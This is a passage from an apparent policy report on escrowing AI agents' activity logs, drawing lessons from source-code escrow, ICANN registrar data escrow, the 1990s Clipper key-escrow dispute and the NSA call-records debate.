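Customers often buy escrow because they fear that the vendor will go bankrupt, but US bankruptcy law can obstruct the release of the code. The trustee who manages a bankrupt company's property for its creditors, or the company itself acting as trustee, can reject a contract under which both sides still have duties. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a federal appeals court let a bankrupt company reject a technology licence. The licensee lost the use of the technology and could only claim damages from a company that had little money.

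An automatic stay also stops anyone from taking the bankrupt company's property without the court's permission. If the deposited code is part of that property, the customer can't collect it, and the custodian may have to hand it to the trustee. In a 1987 case that Raymond describes, a buyer ended its contract with a bankrupt computer supplier without first asking the court to lift the stay. The court awarded punitive damages against the buyer.

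Congress responded to *Lubrizol* with *Public Law 100-506* (1988), which added section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee rejects a licence, the customer can choose to keep its rights to the intellectual property, including its rights under "any agreement supplementary to such contract". The Senate's report on the bill gives source-code escrow as an example of such an agreement. On the customer's written request, the trustee must hand over any intellectual property it holds that the customer is entitled to under the contracts, and must not stop the customer from getting it from someone else, such as a custodian. Similar rules apply until the trustee decides whether to reject the licence, so the trustee can't block access by delaying that decision.

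The customer must keep paying royalties in full and can't deduct money that the vendor owes it. It keeps only the rights it had just before the bankruptcy began, and according to the Senate report the code must already exist by then. Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) points out that the vendor doesn't have to keep maintaining the software. The bank would get the code for its filter but would have to find its own programmers to maintain it.

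Section 365(n) left open whether a contract can release the source code because the vendor files for bankruptcy. Many contracts include such a clause, but it may be unenforceable because another part of the Bankruptcy Code generally overrides clauses that change a contract solely because one party has gone bankrupt. In 2007, Raymond found that neither the Bankruptcy Code nor the courts had clearly settled the conflict, though he thought Congress's intentions favoured release. Lawyers he quotes from the 1980s had a safer solution, which was to make the trigger a failure to maintain the software instead.

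The Supreme Court has since weakened *Lubrizol* further. According to SCOTUSblog's *Mission Product Holdings Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019), the justices held 8–1 that rejecting a contract has the same effect as breaching it, so rejection can't cancel rights the contract has already granted.

Most companies that run AI agents could file under the Bankruptcy Code, though an insured US bank would go through a separate receivership. Section 365(n) would probably not help someone seeking a bankrupt operator's logs, because it protects licensees of intellectual property, not people with claims against the company. The trustee might argue that the sealed logs belong to the company and that the automatic stay blocks their release. *Tempnology* could help the requester if the escrow contract had granted a right to the logs before the operator failed, but that would be a new use of the decision.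 The contract should at least avoid making the operator's insolvency the trigger for release.

### Rare releases and unusable deposits

Lawyers and consultants have long questioned whether source-code escrow is worthwhile. Mezrich (2001), in *Source Code Escrow: An Exercise in Futility?*, argued that it may be unnecessary, citing the life span of the software, the rarity of releases and the move to open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. He also criticised custodians' terms on confidentiality and liability.

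The fact that deposits are rarely released is by itself a weak argument against escrow, because people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Raymond also notes that customers use escrow as leverage in disputes over support, so it may affect a vendor's behaviour without any release. But defective deposits are likely to go unnoticed if customers rarely open them.

*A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*, by Weigl, Binder and colleagues, cites a 2008 critique by Helms and Cheng, who argued that the benefits of escrow don't justify the time and legal fees, and that released material is often unusable. Clarke had warned in *When Your Software Supplier Lets You Down* (1994) that a custodian may promise to store the material properly but is unlikely to guarantee what it contains. He recommended that someone inspect the deposit.

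Even a complete deposit is useless to a customer that can't work with it. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) advises customers to ask whether they have the expertise to host and maintain the code before negotiating for it. The investigators in the Hugging Face case had a similar problem with OpenAI's transcripts.

### Testing up to a full rebuild

The escrow industry guards against bad deposits by testing them before anyone needs them. Weigl and colleagues describe three levels of testing from a 1999 European guide. A standard check tests whether the files are readable and complete, and may include a sample of the documentation. A full check compiles the source code into a program and tests whether it works. A bespoke check adds whatever else the parties agree on, such as whether another programmer could maintain the code. Some custodians also compare the rebuilt program with the one the customer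 is running, which shows whether the vendor has deposited an old version.

Weigl and colleagues automated part of this work and tried their tool on aTunes, an open-source program. The deposit contained everything needed to build the software but lacked some components for running it on Linux. For nine component files, the licence was missing or the tool couldn't read it. Some optional features also relied on outside web services, which could disappear even if the custodian kept the deposited files intact.

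*Why Software Escrow Needs More Than Just Storage* (2025), by the escrow company Escode, lists other common faults, including missing source files, missing build instructions and encrypted files without their passwords. Escode offers tests that range from watching the vendor compile the program to rebuilding it without the vendor's help, and recommends drills in which a customer acts as if the vendor had failed. Codekeeper, another escrow company, automatically checks every client's deposit each month and sells rebuilds and drills separately. Both companies profit from worries about bad deposits. Escode gives no failure rate, and Weigl and colleagues tested only one program, so neither source shows how common unusable deposits are.

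Customers should test a software escrow early. Escode's *Please Release My Software Escrow* warns that the agreement ends once the custodian has processed a release, so customers have to fix any gaps beforehand. Otherwise, they may have to negotiate for further rights with a bankrupt vendor. A log escrow can't end after one release, because several customers may have claims on different days' logs.

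Rebuilding a program from its escrowed source code is a stronger check than the monthly openings in the worked example. If a vendor leaves out a file that the program needs, the rebuild fails or produces a different program. A log has no finished product to compare it with, so a missing entry is harder to spot.

### RegisterFly and the records of domain owners

Domain-name escrow is closer to log escrow than source-code escrow is, because its deposits are records and arrive on a schedule. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's naming system, accredits the registrars that sell names such as example.com. A registrar records who has registered each name. If those records disappear, the owners may struggle to prove which names are theirs.

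ICANN's accreditation agreement already required registrars to escrow data when, around 2001, a task force designed a data format and ICANN planned a trial with volunteer registrars, according to ICANN's *Accredited Registrars*. But ICANN did not make sure that all registrars complied, according to ICANNWiki's *Data Escrow*. When the registrar RegisterFly collapsed in 2007, thousands of customers had difficulty moving their domain names elsewhere, and Domain Name Wire reported that data about owners was lost.

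In May 2007, ICANN published its *Registrar Data Escrow RFP*, seeking a custodian that could take weekly or daily deposits from up to 1,000 registrars and report any that failed to arrive. It chose Iron Mountain, a records-storage company, and began enrolling registrars late that year.

ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024) sets out the current rules. Every registrar must deposit a full set of records once a week. A registrar that handles at least 100,000 registration-years in a quarter (a registration-year is one name registered for one year) must also make a smaller deposit on each of the other days. The smaller deposits must include new names and names transferred from another registrar, but they can leave out changes to existing records. If an owner updates an email address on Tuesday, the escrowed records may therefore show the old one until the next full deposit.

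The registrar calculates a SHA-256 fingerprint of each file, then compresses the file, encrypts it with the custodian's public key and signs it. The custodian decrypts the deposit and automatically checks that the signature and fingerprints match, that required fields are filled in, that email addresses and phone numbers have a valid format, and that no domain appears twice. One faulty record fails the whole deposit. Within 24 hours, the custodian tells ICANN whether the deposit passed, failed or never arrived.

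Once a domain-name data deposit has passed verification, the custodian can't accept another version for the same date. A log custodian should have the same rule. Otherwise, a bank that discovered a fraud could replace Tuesday's log on Wednesday.

These checks mostly cover form. They would catch a blank owner field but not a false name with a plausible email address. They also work only if the custodian can read everything, including the names and addresses of people who pay for a privacy service to keep those details off the public record. The custodian in the bank's escrow can't read the logs. It could immediately report a missing or late deposit to an outsider, but it would need an auditor and the key holders to check the quality of the contents.

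Domain records are also easier to repair than activity logs. Each full deposit replaces the one before, so next week's deposit can make up for a bad one this week. When a registrar chooses its own custodian, ICANN requires the custodian to destroy deposits after a year, unless the registrar and custodian agree on a longer period. Each deposit of an activity log covers only its own period, so if the deposit for 5 May is empty, no later deposit will contain that day's payments.

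### ICANN's power to open the records

ICANN can use the records to keep a registrar's customers connected to their domain names if the registrar's accreditation ends or expires without renewal, according to Escode's *Registrar Data Escrow Service*. Either event is objective and has a date, although ICANN itself decides whether to end an accreditation. To get the records, ICANN sends the custodian a digitally signed notice. The custodian has 24 hours to decrypt the records, re-encrypt them with ICANN's public key and send them to ICANN. It had five business days when the programme began, according to WHTop's *ICANN and Iron Mountain Complete Registrar Data Escrow QA*.

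The specifications give the registrar no time to object, though the custodian must tell ICANN if the law requires further notice. ICANN may use the data only for the transition. Quick release makes sense because domain owners can lose control of their websites and email while they wait. The log contains information about other people, and the bank's customer has already lost its money, so allowing a week for objections does little harm by comparison.

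InternetNews.me's *German Company to Handle all Domain Registration Data Escrow* (2023) describes escrow as important when other registrars failed after RegisterFly, but this is a general recollection by someone in the industry. ICANN's specifications describe only how a release should work. Neither is good evidence of how complete the records were when ICANN needed them.

### Who pays, and who wants a good deposit

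| | Source code | Domain records | The bank's agent logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of release | To keep software working | To keep domain names with their owners | To find out what the agent did |
| Effect of the depositor's objection | It stops the release until the two sides settle the dispute | The specifications provide for none | The key holders consider it and decide |
| Who pays the custodian | Whoever the contract names | ICANN, unless the registrar picks its own custodian | Probably the bank, unless someone else arranges it |
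| Who has a reason to test deposits | The customer | ICANN | Customers who may not yet know they will need the log |

A software vendor may resent escrow, but it rarely gains much from depositing bad code. If the vendor fails, its owners have little reason to care whether a former customer can rebuild the program. But a bank that deposits its AI agents' logs has a direct interest in making a bad deposit whenever the log would help someone sue it. Source-code and domain-name escrow companies sell protection against a supplier's disappearance, so their experience is of little use in predicting how a solvent depositor behaves when the custodian holds evidence against it.

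Software customers can also bargain for a good deposit. DoD ESI's *Commercial Software Licensing*, training slides from a US defence purchasing programme, tells buyers to verify the deposit and pay the licence fee only once it complies. Overly and Karlyn, in *Source Code Escrow Agreements*, suggest making the vendor pay for the test if the deposit fails. But a victim of the bank's agent may have had no dealings with the bank before the loss, and so no chance to bargain for a good deposit. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in how OpenAI kept its transcripts.

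The custodian also has a conflict of interest if the depositor chooses and pays it. VITA's *Source code escrow*, from the purchasing manual of the US state of Virginia, says that the supplier typically selects the custodian. A log custodian would annoy its client, the bank, by rejecting poor deposits, and it might never face consequences for accepting them, because custodians usually resist liability and nobody may ever open the files.

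ICANN weakens this conflict by paying for a custodian that any registrar can use for free. A registrar that prefers another approved custodian must pay for it, and the two can't share owners, managers or staff. ICANN can audit any custodian's records and systems, and it receives reports of missed deposits directly. It can also withdraw the accreditation that registrars need to do business. For bank logs, a regulator or a payment network could take on this role by charging every bank a fee and choosing the custodian itself. Someone would have to receive the reports of missed deposits and act on them, or the escrow could fail as it did before RegisterFly's collapse.

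ICANN's approach can leave many depositors reliant on one company. In July 2023 it made the German company DENIC its only designated custodian, and another custodian, NCC Group, was due to stop serving registrars in November 2024, according to ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Agent Transition Resources*. A registrar can change custodians fairly easily because its next full deposit recreates everything that matters. To change custodians, the bank would have to move up to two years of sealed logs and the receipts that prove when each one arrived.

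The contract must also specify what happens if the client stops paying. Under the usual source-code terms that Baldia describes, a custodian can end the agreement if its client hasn't paid within about 30 days of notice, and the custodian then returns the deposit to the depositor. In a log escrow, the bank could use that clause to take back the evidence by not paying. The bank should pay for the full two years when it makes each deposit, and a custodian that withdraws should have to pass the logs to a successor.

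## The Clipper chip and the key-escrow dispute of the 1990s

In April 1993 the US government proposed an escrow whose releases would help the police, unlike the escrows that software buyers and domain owners want because a release helps them. Telephone scramblers would contain an encryption chip, known as Clipper, and two federal agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so that investigators with a wiretap order could listen in. The government had abandoned the plan by the end of the decade. Some of the researchers' objections would also apply to an escrow of the bank's agent logs, while others applied only because Clipper dealt with live calls.

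### How the chip worked

In 1992, AT&T announced a telephone scrambler with no means of police access. It plugged in between a telephone's handset and base and encrypted calls to anyone else who owned one. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the government feared criminals would use it. The National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative chip, and AT&T agreed to switch to it. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the devices, which cost over $1,000 each.

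Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the NSA. Its keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for the standard cipher of the time, which allowed about 16.8 million times as many possible keys. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) defended the secrecy by arguing that anyone who knew the cipher could build a version without the police access.

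For each call, the two devices agreed on a new session key and used it to encrypt both sides of the conversation. Each device also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, which had three parts.

| Part | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the chip's own "unit key" | 80 bits | Lets investigators decrypt the call once they have the unit key |
| Chip's serial number | 32 bits | Tells investigators which unit key to request |
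| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip reject a false field |

The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all compatible chips shared. The receiving chip decrypted the field, tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if the test failed. The designers wanted to stop people from using Skipjack for calls that the police couldn't decrypt.

### Splitting the unit key

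Each chip had one permanent unit key. Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, describe how the government created and stored these keys. Smid managed the programme at NIST, and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. A workstation in a secure facility generated each key and split it into two components. One went to NIST and the other to the Automated Systems Division of the Treasury, which was separate from the Treasury's law-enforcement agencies.

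The split used an operation called exclusive-or (XOR), which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. With eight bits instead of 80, it might look like this:

| | Bits |
|---|---|
| Unit key | 10110010 |
| NIST's component, chosen at random | 01101100 |
| Treasury's component, the XOR of the two above | 11011110 |

Anyone with both components can XOR them to get 10110010 back. As with Shamir's shares, a thief who has only one component can't rule out any key. For example, a thief with NIST's component can't rule out 00001111, because the Treasury's component would then be 01100011, which is as likely as any other value. The Department of Justice (1994) was therefore correct in claiming that having one component made decryption no more feasible than having neither.

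Splitting the 80-bit key into two 40-bit halves would have been much less secure, because a thief with one half would have had only 2⁴⁰ keys left to try, or about 1.1 trillion.

Recovering a key took both components, so losing either one would have made the key unrecoverable, a problem the cryptographers' association had in its 2025 election. Each agency therefore kept four copies of its components on floppy disks, in two double-locked safes. But the split couldn't protect a key while the workstation was generating it, because the workstation briefly held the whole key. Officers from both agencies therefore had to be present, and afterwards they ran a program to erase the key data. An outside gateway that encrypted the bank's logs would need similar supervision, because it would create the daily keys.

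### From wiretap order to decryption

Denning and Smid describe the release procedure as it stood in mid-1994, before the agencies had released any operational components. It would have worked like this:

1. Investigators get a court order and take it to the telephone company, which routes the suspect's line to a monitoring site.
2. If the calls seem to be encrypted, the investigators pass them through a "decrypt processor", a PC with a special circuit board. It uses the family key to open the access field and displays the chip's serial number.
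3. The investigators send both agencies a certification that states the legal authority for the wiretap, its end date, and the serial numbers of the chip and the decrypt processor. A government lawyer confirms the authority.
4. At each agency, two officers open a safe, copy the component onto a disk and carry it to the monitoring site.
5. The officers check the processor's serial number, load their components and type in the date when the order expires. The processor combines the components into the unit key.
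6. The unit key unlocks the session key for each call, which unlocks the call. The investigators can also decrypt calls that they recorded while waiting.
7. By the time the order expires, an investigator erases the unit key. Each agency receives a confirmation, and if none arrives it alerts the Department of Justice.

Under the Department of Justice's *Authorization Procedures for Release of Encryption Key Components in Conjunction with Intercepts* (1994), NIST and the Treasury each had to release their key component once they received a proper certification. The certification had to identify the court order, for instance by docket number, but investigators didn't have to show the agencies the order itself. In federal cases, the lawyer's confirmation could arrive later. The agencies could protect a key against a thief or a single corrupt officer, but they were poorly placed to stop an investigator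 who lied on a correctly completed form.

The procedures also gave suspects no remedy if investigators broke the rules on releasing keys, and a suspect could not use the violation to keep otherwise lawful recordings out of court. The bank's escrow contract should be stricter. For example, it could require an investigator who reads logs from the wrong days to compensate the customers whose records are in them.

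Another weakness was that a unit key could open every call its chip encrypted, past or future. An industry group pointed this out, and NIST replied that administrative procedures would control how investigators used the key and that later chips could add technical limits. The bank's escrow has a technical limit from the start, because each daily key opens only one day's log.

### The government's case

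Jo Ann Harris, who headed the Justice Department's Criminal Division, presented the government's case for Clipper to a Senate subcommittee (*Statement of Jo Ann Harris*, 1994). She said that evidence from electronic surveillance had helped convict more than 22,000 felons over the previous decade, and that cheap encryption would soon let drug traffickers and other organised criminals hide their calls. She said Clipper would be voluntary and would give the public stronger encryption than it had, while the police would still need a court's authorisation to listen.

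That last promise left open why a criminal would choose a scrambler that the police could unlock. Harris expected many criminals to choose it anyway because it would be easy to get, simple to use and compatible with the equipment of legitimate businesses. This was plausible only if Clipper became the standard, which would have required millions of people with nothing to hide to buy it first.

### Blaze's false access field

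In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use Skipjack without giving the police access. The NSA had lent him a prototype card containing Capstone, a more advanced version of Clipper designed for computers, and had agreed to let him publish his results.

The receiving chip had the session key and the family key but not the sender's unit key, so it couldn't verify the encrypted session key inside the access field and had to rely on the checksum. Because the checksum was only 16 bits long, a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could test random strings on his own card until one passed. Investigators who decrypted the forged field with the family key would find a random serial number and a useless random session key.

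Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, measured about 38 milliseconds per test, so finding a false field would take an average of 65,536 tests, or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working in parallel would reduce the average to under 45 seconds. A 42-minute wait was too long for a phone call but acceptable for email or stored files, and Blaze built a working file-encryption program that used the method.

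NIST (1994) replied that government researchers had known users could defeat the access feature and had accepted this because doing so would take substantial time and trouble. But Blaze pointed out that only the person who wrote the software to do this would need any skill, since others could download it.

He also considered repairs. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average search time on one card to about five years, but the field had no room for it. Production cards could lock after too many failed tests, as Denning and Smid said they might, but then someone could disable a card by sending it noise. Neither repair would have stopped two users who both wanted to avoid the police. They could encrypt the access field before sending it, or have each device generate its own field and never send one.

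Blaze observed that Clipper tried to guarantee access for a third party that took no active part in the conversation. The callers gained nothing from sending a valid field, and investigators would discover a false one only when they needed it. Log escrow has the same problem. In the bank's escrow, the absent party is the future victim, and the custodian, like the receiving chip, can check only the form of what it receives, not its contents.

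### Why Clipper failed

NIST received 298 comments from industry and individuals, and nearly all opposed the standard. Of these, 225 came through a campaign by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, so the comments were not all independent. Still, 19 of the 22 industry organisations that commented complained that the government had not explained how the escrow system would work. NIST adopted the standard anyway in February 1994. It estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

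Congress had authorised $800,000 for a two-year study of encryption policy by the National Research Council, which advises the government on science. In answers to the Senate, NIST called the administration's own review thorough but accepted that the study might identify new approaches. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the council's 1996 report, found that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. It recommended that no law bar anyone in the US from making, selling or using any form of encryption. The council considered it premature to promote escrow aggressively and advised the government to explore escrow for its own uses first. A government interested in log escrow could likewise start with the AI agents in its own departments.

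AT&T was the only company to make a full product with Clipper. The government mainly used export controls to encourage companies to adopt the chip. Companies needed a special licence to sell strong encryption abroad, and Clipper products would get one more easily. After several attempts to revive key escrow, the government relaxed the export rules around the end of the decade.

In his 2011 retrospective, Blaze wrote that his discovery may have hastened Clipper's end but that the plan would probably have failed without it. The growing database of keys would have been an attractive target. Clipper also required special hardware at a time when ordinary software could encrypt data at almost no extra cost. Log escrow can run on ordinary software, though the bank would still have to pay the custodian, key holders and auditors.

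Blaze also questioned whether the police had needed Clipper. In the latest official report he had, investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often get readable data from a computer at one end of the conversation. The wiretap figures date from before encrypted messaging became common on phones, so they are weak evidence about police work today. The point about readable copies still applies to AI agents, because the operator's own system handles the data in readable form. Investigators therefore don't need a way into encrypted traffic if the operator has kept a log.

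### The 1997 objections, applied to logs

After Clipper, the government proposed broader schemes under the name "key recovery". In response, 11 cryptographers and security researchers, including Blaze, studied the technical risks of any system that gave the police fast, secret access to encrypted data. Their report, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), concluded that such a system would be less secure, more expensive and harder to use than one without police access, no matter how its designers stored or split the keys.

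Their objections were strongest for communications. If a phone call's key is lost, the two devices can agree on a new one, so callers have no reason to leave a copy with anyone. A company may want a spare key to stored files that it can't recreate, such as an activity log, so that it can read its own data. This commercial demand for key recovery doesn't show that banks would want log escrow, because the bank would be depositing its log partly so that other people could use it against the bank.

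**Forward secrecy.** With forward secrecy, the devices destroy each call's key when the call ends, so someone who steals a later key can't decrypt that call. Key recovery removes this protection because somebody has to keep the means to decrypt old calls. Log escrow doesn't have to change how data is encrypted in transit. The bank's agent can connect to the model and the payment network with temporary keys and destroy them afterwards, while the bank's software makes a separate encrypted copy of the log for the custodian.

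Escrow's effect on confidentiality depends on how long the bank would otherwise have kept readable logs. If it would have kept them for two years, sealing them improves confidentiality. If it would have deleted them after 30 days, escrow leaves 23 more months in which a thief with enough shares could read them. For a customer with zero data retention and no logs of its own, nearly all of this risk would be new.

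By 1997, US rules required escrow agents to answer government requests within two hours, day or night. Abelson and colleagues counted more than 17,000 law-enforcement agencies in the US alone that might make such requests. Before releasing anything, an agent would have to verify the investigator, the court order, the target and the dates. They expected the two-hour deadline to cause mistakes and let forged requests through. They also estimated that splitting each key in half would at least double the cost of the escrow agents.

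The bank's escrow would handle far fewer requests, and its key holders would have at least a week for most of them. However, they would need a faster procedure for emergencies, such as an agent that was still sending money to fraudsters, and anyone forging a request would have good reason to call it an emergency. The bank could avoid most of this danger by using its own readable copy in emergencies, as long as the loss was less than 30 days old. The cost objection applies more directly, since five key holders are likely to cost more per client than Clipper's two agents.

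**Insider abuse.** People who work for an escrow agent may misuse their access because of greed, ideology or blackmail. Abelson and colleagues were especially worried that the police would get keys without telling the owner, since a vigilant owner is normally the first to notice an improper release. The bank would be told of most requests for its logs and could object, unless a court ordered secrecy. Most of its customers would never hear that an investigator had read about their payments, so they would depend on their trustee to object for them.

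### The concentrated target

Abelson and colleagues also raised Blaze's "fat target" objection, that an escrow agent's collection of many clients' keys would attract thieves.

The worked example gave each of the bank's five key holders a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, which meant a 0.008% chance that enough shares would leak to open a log. If 100 banks used the same five holders and each holder's risk stayed at 2%, a leak would be no more likely, but it would expose all 100 banks. Thieves would try harder for the larger prize, though. If this raised each holder's risk to 6%, the chance of a leak would rise to about 0.2%, or 25 times the original figure. Splitting a key makes an attack more difficult, but the advantage shrinks quickly as the holders become more attractive targets.

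Using different key holders for different banks would limit the damage. It would also reduce one of the benefits of log escrow, since a single custodian that held many companies' logs could help a victim like Hugging Face. As a compromise, the banks could share a custodian, which has only encrypted files, but choose separate groups of key holders.

*Keys Under Doormats* (2015), by Abelson, Anderson and 13 colleagues, repeated the warning after officials in the US and Britain again asked for access to encrypted data. By then there was better evidence from Vodafone Greece, where intruders in 2004 and 2005 had used the network's built-in wiretapping functions to listen to about 100 phones, including those of senior government officials. The case showed that an outsider could take over a system meant for lawful access, although it involved live interception and no escrowed keys.

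A larger breach became public in October 2024, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers linked to China had broken into several US telecommunications companies and might have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders.

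The agencies did not say in their statement that the hackers had entered through the wiretapping systems or used them to listen to calls, so the statement is weaker evidence than the Greek case that police access creates a new way in. It does show that information about lawful surveillance is worth stealing, because it can reveal whom the authorities are watching. The custodian and key holders in a log escrow would hold similar information in their files of requests, so they should encrypt those files and delete them on schedule too.

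### Pressure to widen the triggers

The standard NIST proposed in 1993 covered voice, fax and computer data sent through the telephone system. In response, 200 individuals and five industry organisations asked for a guarantee that the standard was not a first step towards banning other encryption. NIST replied that the standard was voluntary and that the administration would not propose a law to limit encryption.

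No ban followed, but the government expanded its plans without having to break its promise about legislation. By 1997, according to Abelson and colleagues, it was proposing recovery for virtually all encryption keys, including those for stored files, and using export rules to encourage adoption.

An escrow of agent logs could expand in a similar way. Suppose the bank's contract at first allowed release only to customers who had lost money. A tax authority or an employer investigating its staff might then ask for the same records. Each could argue that the logs already existed and that one more trigger would add little burden. A contract can make such changes difficult, for example by requiring the customers' trustee to agree to each new trigger and limiting new triggers to future deposits. But a legislature can override the contract, and the best protection then is to have destroyed the old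 keys on schedule.

### Releases that leave public evidence

The US government planned to record every release of a Clipper key, and the Justice Department would have audited the records. But the department also used the keys. Researchers have since looked for ways to let the public check on secret access without revealing the investigations behind it.

Frankle, Park and colleagues designed one such system for US courts in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018). When a judge approves a secret surveillance order, the court publishes a commitment, which is similar to a fingerprint but mixes in a random secret so that nobody can guess the contents. The police and the company that supplies the data publish commitments to their own actions, along with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A proof could show, for example, that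 the police asked for no more than the judge allowed. The courts can also jointly calculate statistics, such as the number of orders for a certain kind of data, without showing each other their individual figures. Frankle and colleagues found these methods efficient enough for the whole federal court system.

In the bank's case, the custodian could publish a commitment to each request, and the key holders could later prove that they had released only the days the request named. If the bank's customers became entitled to see the request, they could check that nobody had altered it. However, the system can't reveal a release if everyone involved publishes nothing. Three key holders could secretly give their shares to an investigator, and the public record would show no gap.

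Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer tried to close this loophole in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021). In their designs, investigators can't decrypt anything unless evidence of the warrant is already on a public ledger. Access to messages sent after a warrant takes effect needs only fairly standard cryptography, but their design for opening earlier messages uses extractable witness encryption. This locks data so that only someone who can prove a stated fact, in this case that a valid warrant appears on the ledger, can open it. Nobody has a practical and secure way to build this kind of encryption.

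Log escrow is one of the difficult cases, because the bank encrypts each log long before anyone asks for it. *Universally Composable Auditable Surveillance* (2023), by Fetzer, Klooß and colleagues, avoids the impractical encryption by dividing short-lived, user-specific secrets among several parties. These parties help open a secret only after a request meets set conditions, and every approved request adds to an audit trail and to public statistics. The guarantee depends on enough of the parties following the rules. The bank's escrow already depends on its key holders in this way, so it could adopt a simpler version in which each holder's software releases a share only after finding the request on a public ledger. This would stop a careless holder or a single dishonest one from bypassing the ledger, but three holders could still bypass it if they replaced their software and worked together.

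Even a bare count can reveal too much when releases are rare. If the bank's escrow reported one release for July, a newspaper that knew of the supplier's complaint could guess which customer was involved. To reduce this risk, several banks could publish a combined total, or the custodian could wait until the end of the year to publish its count.

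## Telephone records: a third-party custodian considered but not adopted

The Clipper plan would have stored keys for decrypting future phone calls. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA, which had designed the Clipper chip, collected records of who called whom for millions of people. When this became public in 2013, a panel of presidential advisers suggested that either phone companies or a private custodian hold the records and release them only under a court order, and Congress chose the phone companies.

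### What the NSA held

The NSA first collected the records on the president's authority alone. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court), which approves intelligence surveillance in secret, accepted the government's argument that Section 215, a law on business records, allowed bulk collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal body, concluded in 2014 that Section 215 did not allow it.

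According to the advisers' report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (Clarke, Morell and colleagues, 2013), certain phone companies in the programme continually sent the NSA a record of every call that passed through their systems. Each record gave the two numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not what anyone said, the subscriber's name or the phone's location. The NSA deleted records after five years.

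An analyst could search the records only from a phone number for which there was a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to a listed terrorist organisation. Two trained employees and a supervisor had to agree that the number met this standard. The search returned every number that had been in contact with the first one, and usually every number in contact with those. If each phone had 100 contacts, two steps would reach 10,000 numbers and a third would reach a million. In 2012 the NSA searched from 288 numbers and sent the FBI 12 tips.

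The FISA court set these rules but did not approve individual searches, and in 2009 it learned that the NSA had been breaking them. For two and a half years, the NSA's software had compared all incoming records with an "alert list" of phone numbers, almost 90% of which did not meet the standard of suspicion. Analysts had also searched from 2,373 foreign numbers without first checking that the numbers met this standard, some without knowing that they were searching this database. Judge Reggie Walton found the violations unintentional, but he required the court's approval for each search until September, when the NSA persuaded him that it had fixed the causes.

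The NSA could break the rules by accident because it held readable records and ran the software that searched them. A similar mistake by the bank's custodian would not expose readable logs, since the custodian has no keys. The bank's key holders could still approve a request they had misunderstood, but at least three of them would have to make that mistake.

### Why the advisers distrusted access rules

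Clarke and colleagues also considered an imaginary database of everyone's bank, medical, travel and internet records, and decided that it would be unacceptable even if officials could search it only with good reason. Any standard short of certainty would expose some innocent people, and one search would reveal far more about them than an ordinary police search. An employee might break the rules out of spite or for blackmail, or an outsider might break in. Future leaders might decide that the data was "there for the plucking".

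A split key protects records well against a dishonest employee or a thief, but much less against future leaders. It does not protect an innocent person whose records are next to the ones an investigator needs.

The advisers also rejected the argument that people who share information with a company don't mind others seeing it. People need phones and bank accounts, and still expect privacy when using them. This matters for the bank's logs, which contain data about people who never agreed to the escrow. The bank's customers might at least find the arrangement in their contracts, but a clerk whose name and direct phone number appear on a supplier's invoice has no contract with the bank and will probably never hear that a custodian has stored those details.

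### The private custodian

Clarke and colleagues recommended that the government stop storing call records in bulk and leave them with the phone companies or a private third party. The government would need a FISA court order for each disclosure, based on reasonable grounds to believe that the information was relevant to an investigation. They wanted to try the phone companies first and turn to a specially designated private organisation only if searching each company separately proved too inefficient, the programme had shown substantial value and Congress expressly authorised it.

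They did not think the programme had shown much value so far. They found that the information it contributed to terrorism investigations had not been essential to preventing attacks, and that the government could readily have obtained it in time with ordinary orders for particular records.

In a January 2014 speech, published as The White House's *President Obama Speaks on U.S. Intelligence Programs* (2014), President Obama agreed that the government should stop holding the records but saw problems with both alternatives. Relying on the phone companies might require them to change their procedures in ways that raised new privacy concerns. He said a third party with a single database would be doing the government's job "with more expense, more legal ambiguity, potentially less accountability", and he doubted that this would reassure the public. In the meantime, he limited searches to two steps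 and required a judge's approval except in emergencies.

Obama gave no figures for the expense and did not explain the legal ambiguity. His point about accountability is the strongest of the three. Congress, the courts and inspectors general can examine an intelligence agency, and voters can punish the government that runs it. It is less clear who would examine a private company holding the same records, or whom the public could blame if it released too much.

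All three doubts apply in some form to the bank's escrow. The bank has to pay a custodian and several key holders, and it is uncertain whether the Stored Communications Act covers the custodian. The log escrow has an advantage on accountability because its purpose is to let outsiders check the bank. Its custodian stands between the bank and people the bank may have harmed, rather than between the public and a government agency, as a private custodian of phone records would have. But the log custodian would need someone to supervise it, as ICANN supervises the custodians of domain records.

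### What Congress chose

In March 2014 Obama proposed leaving the records with the phone companies, and Congress adopted this approach the following year. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 114–23* (2015), known as the USA FREEDOM Act, banned bulk collection under Section 215 and set up a new procedure for terrorism investigations:

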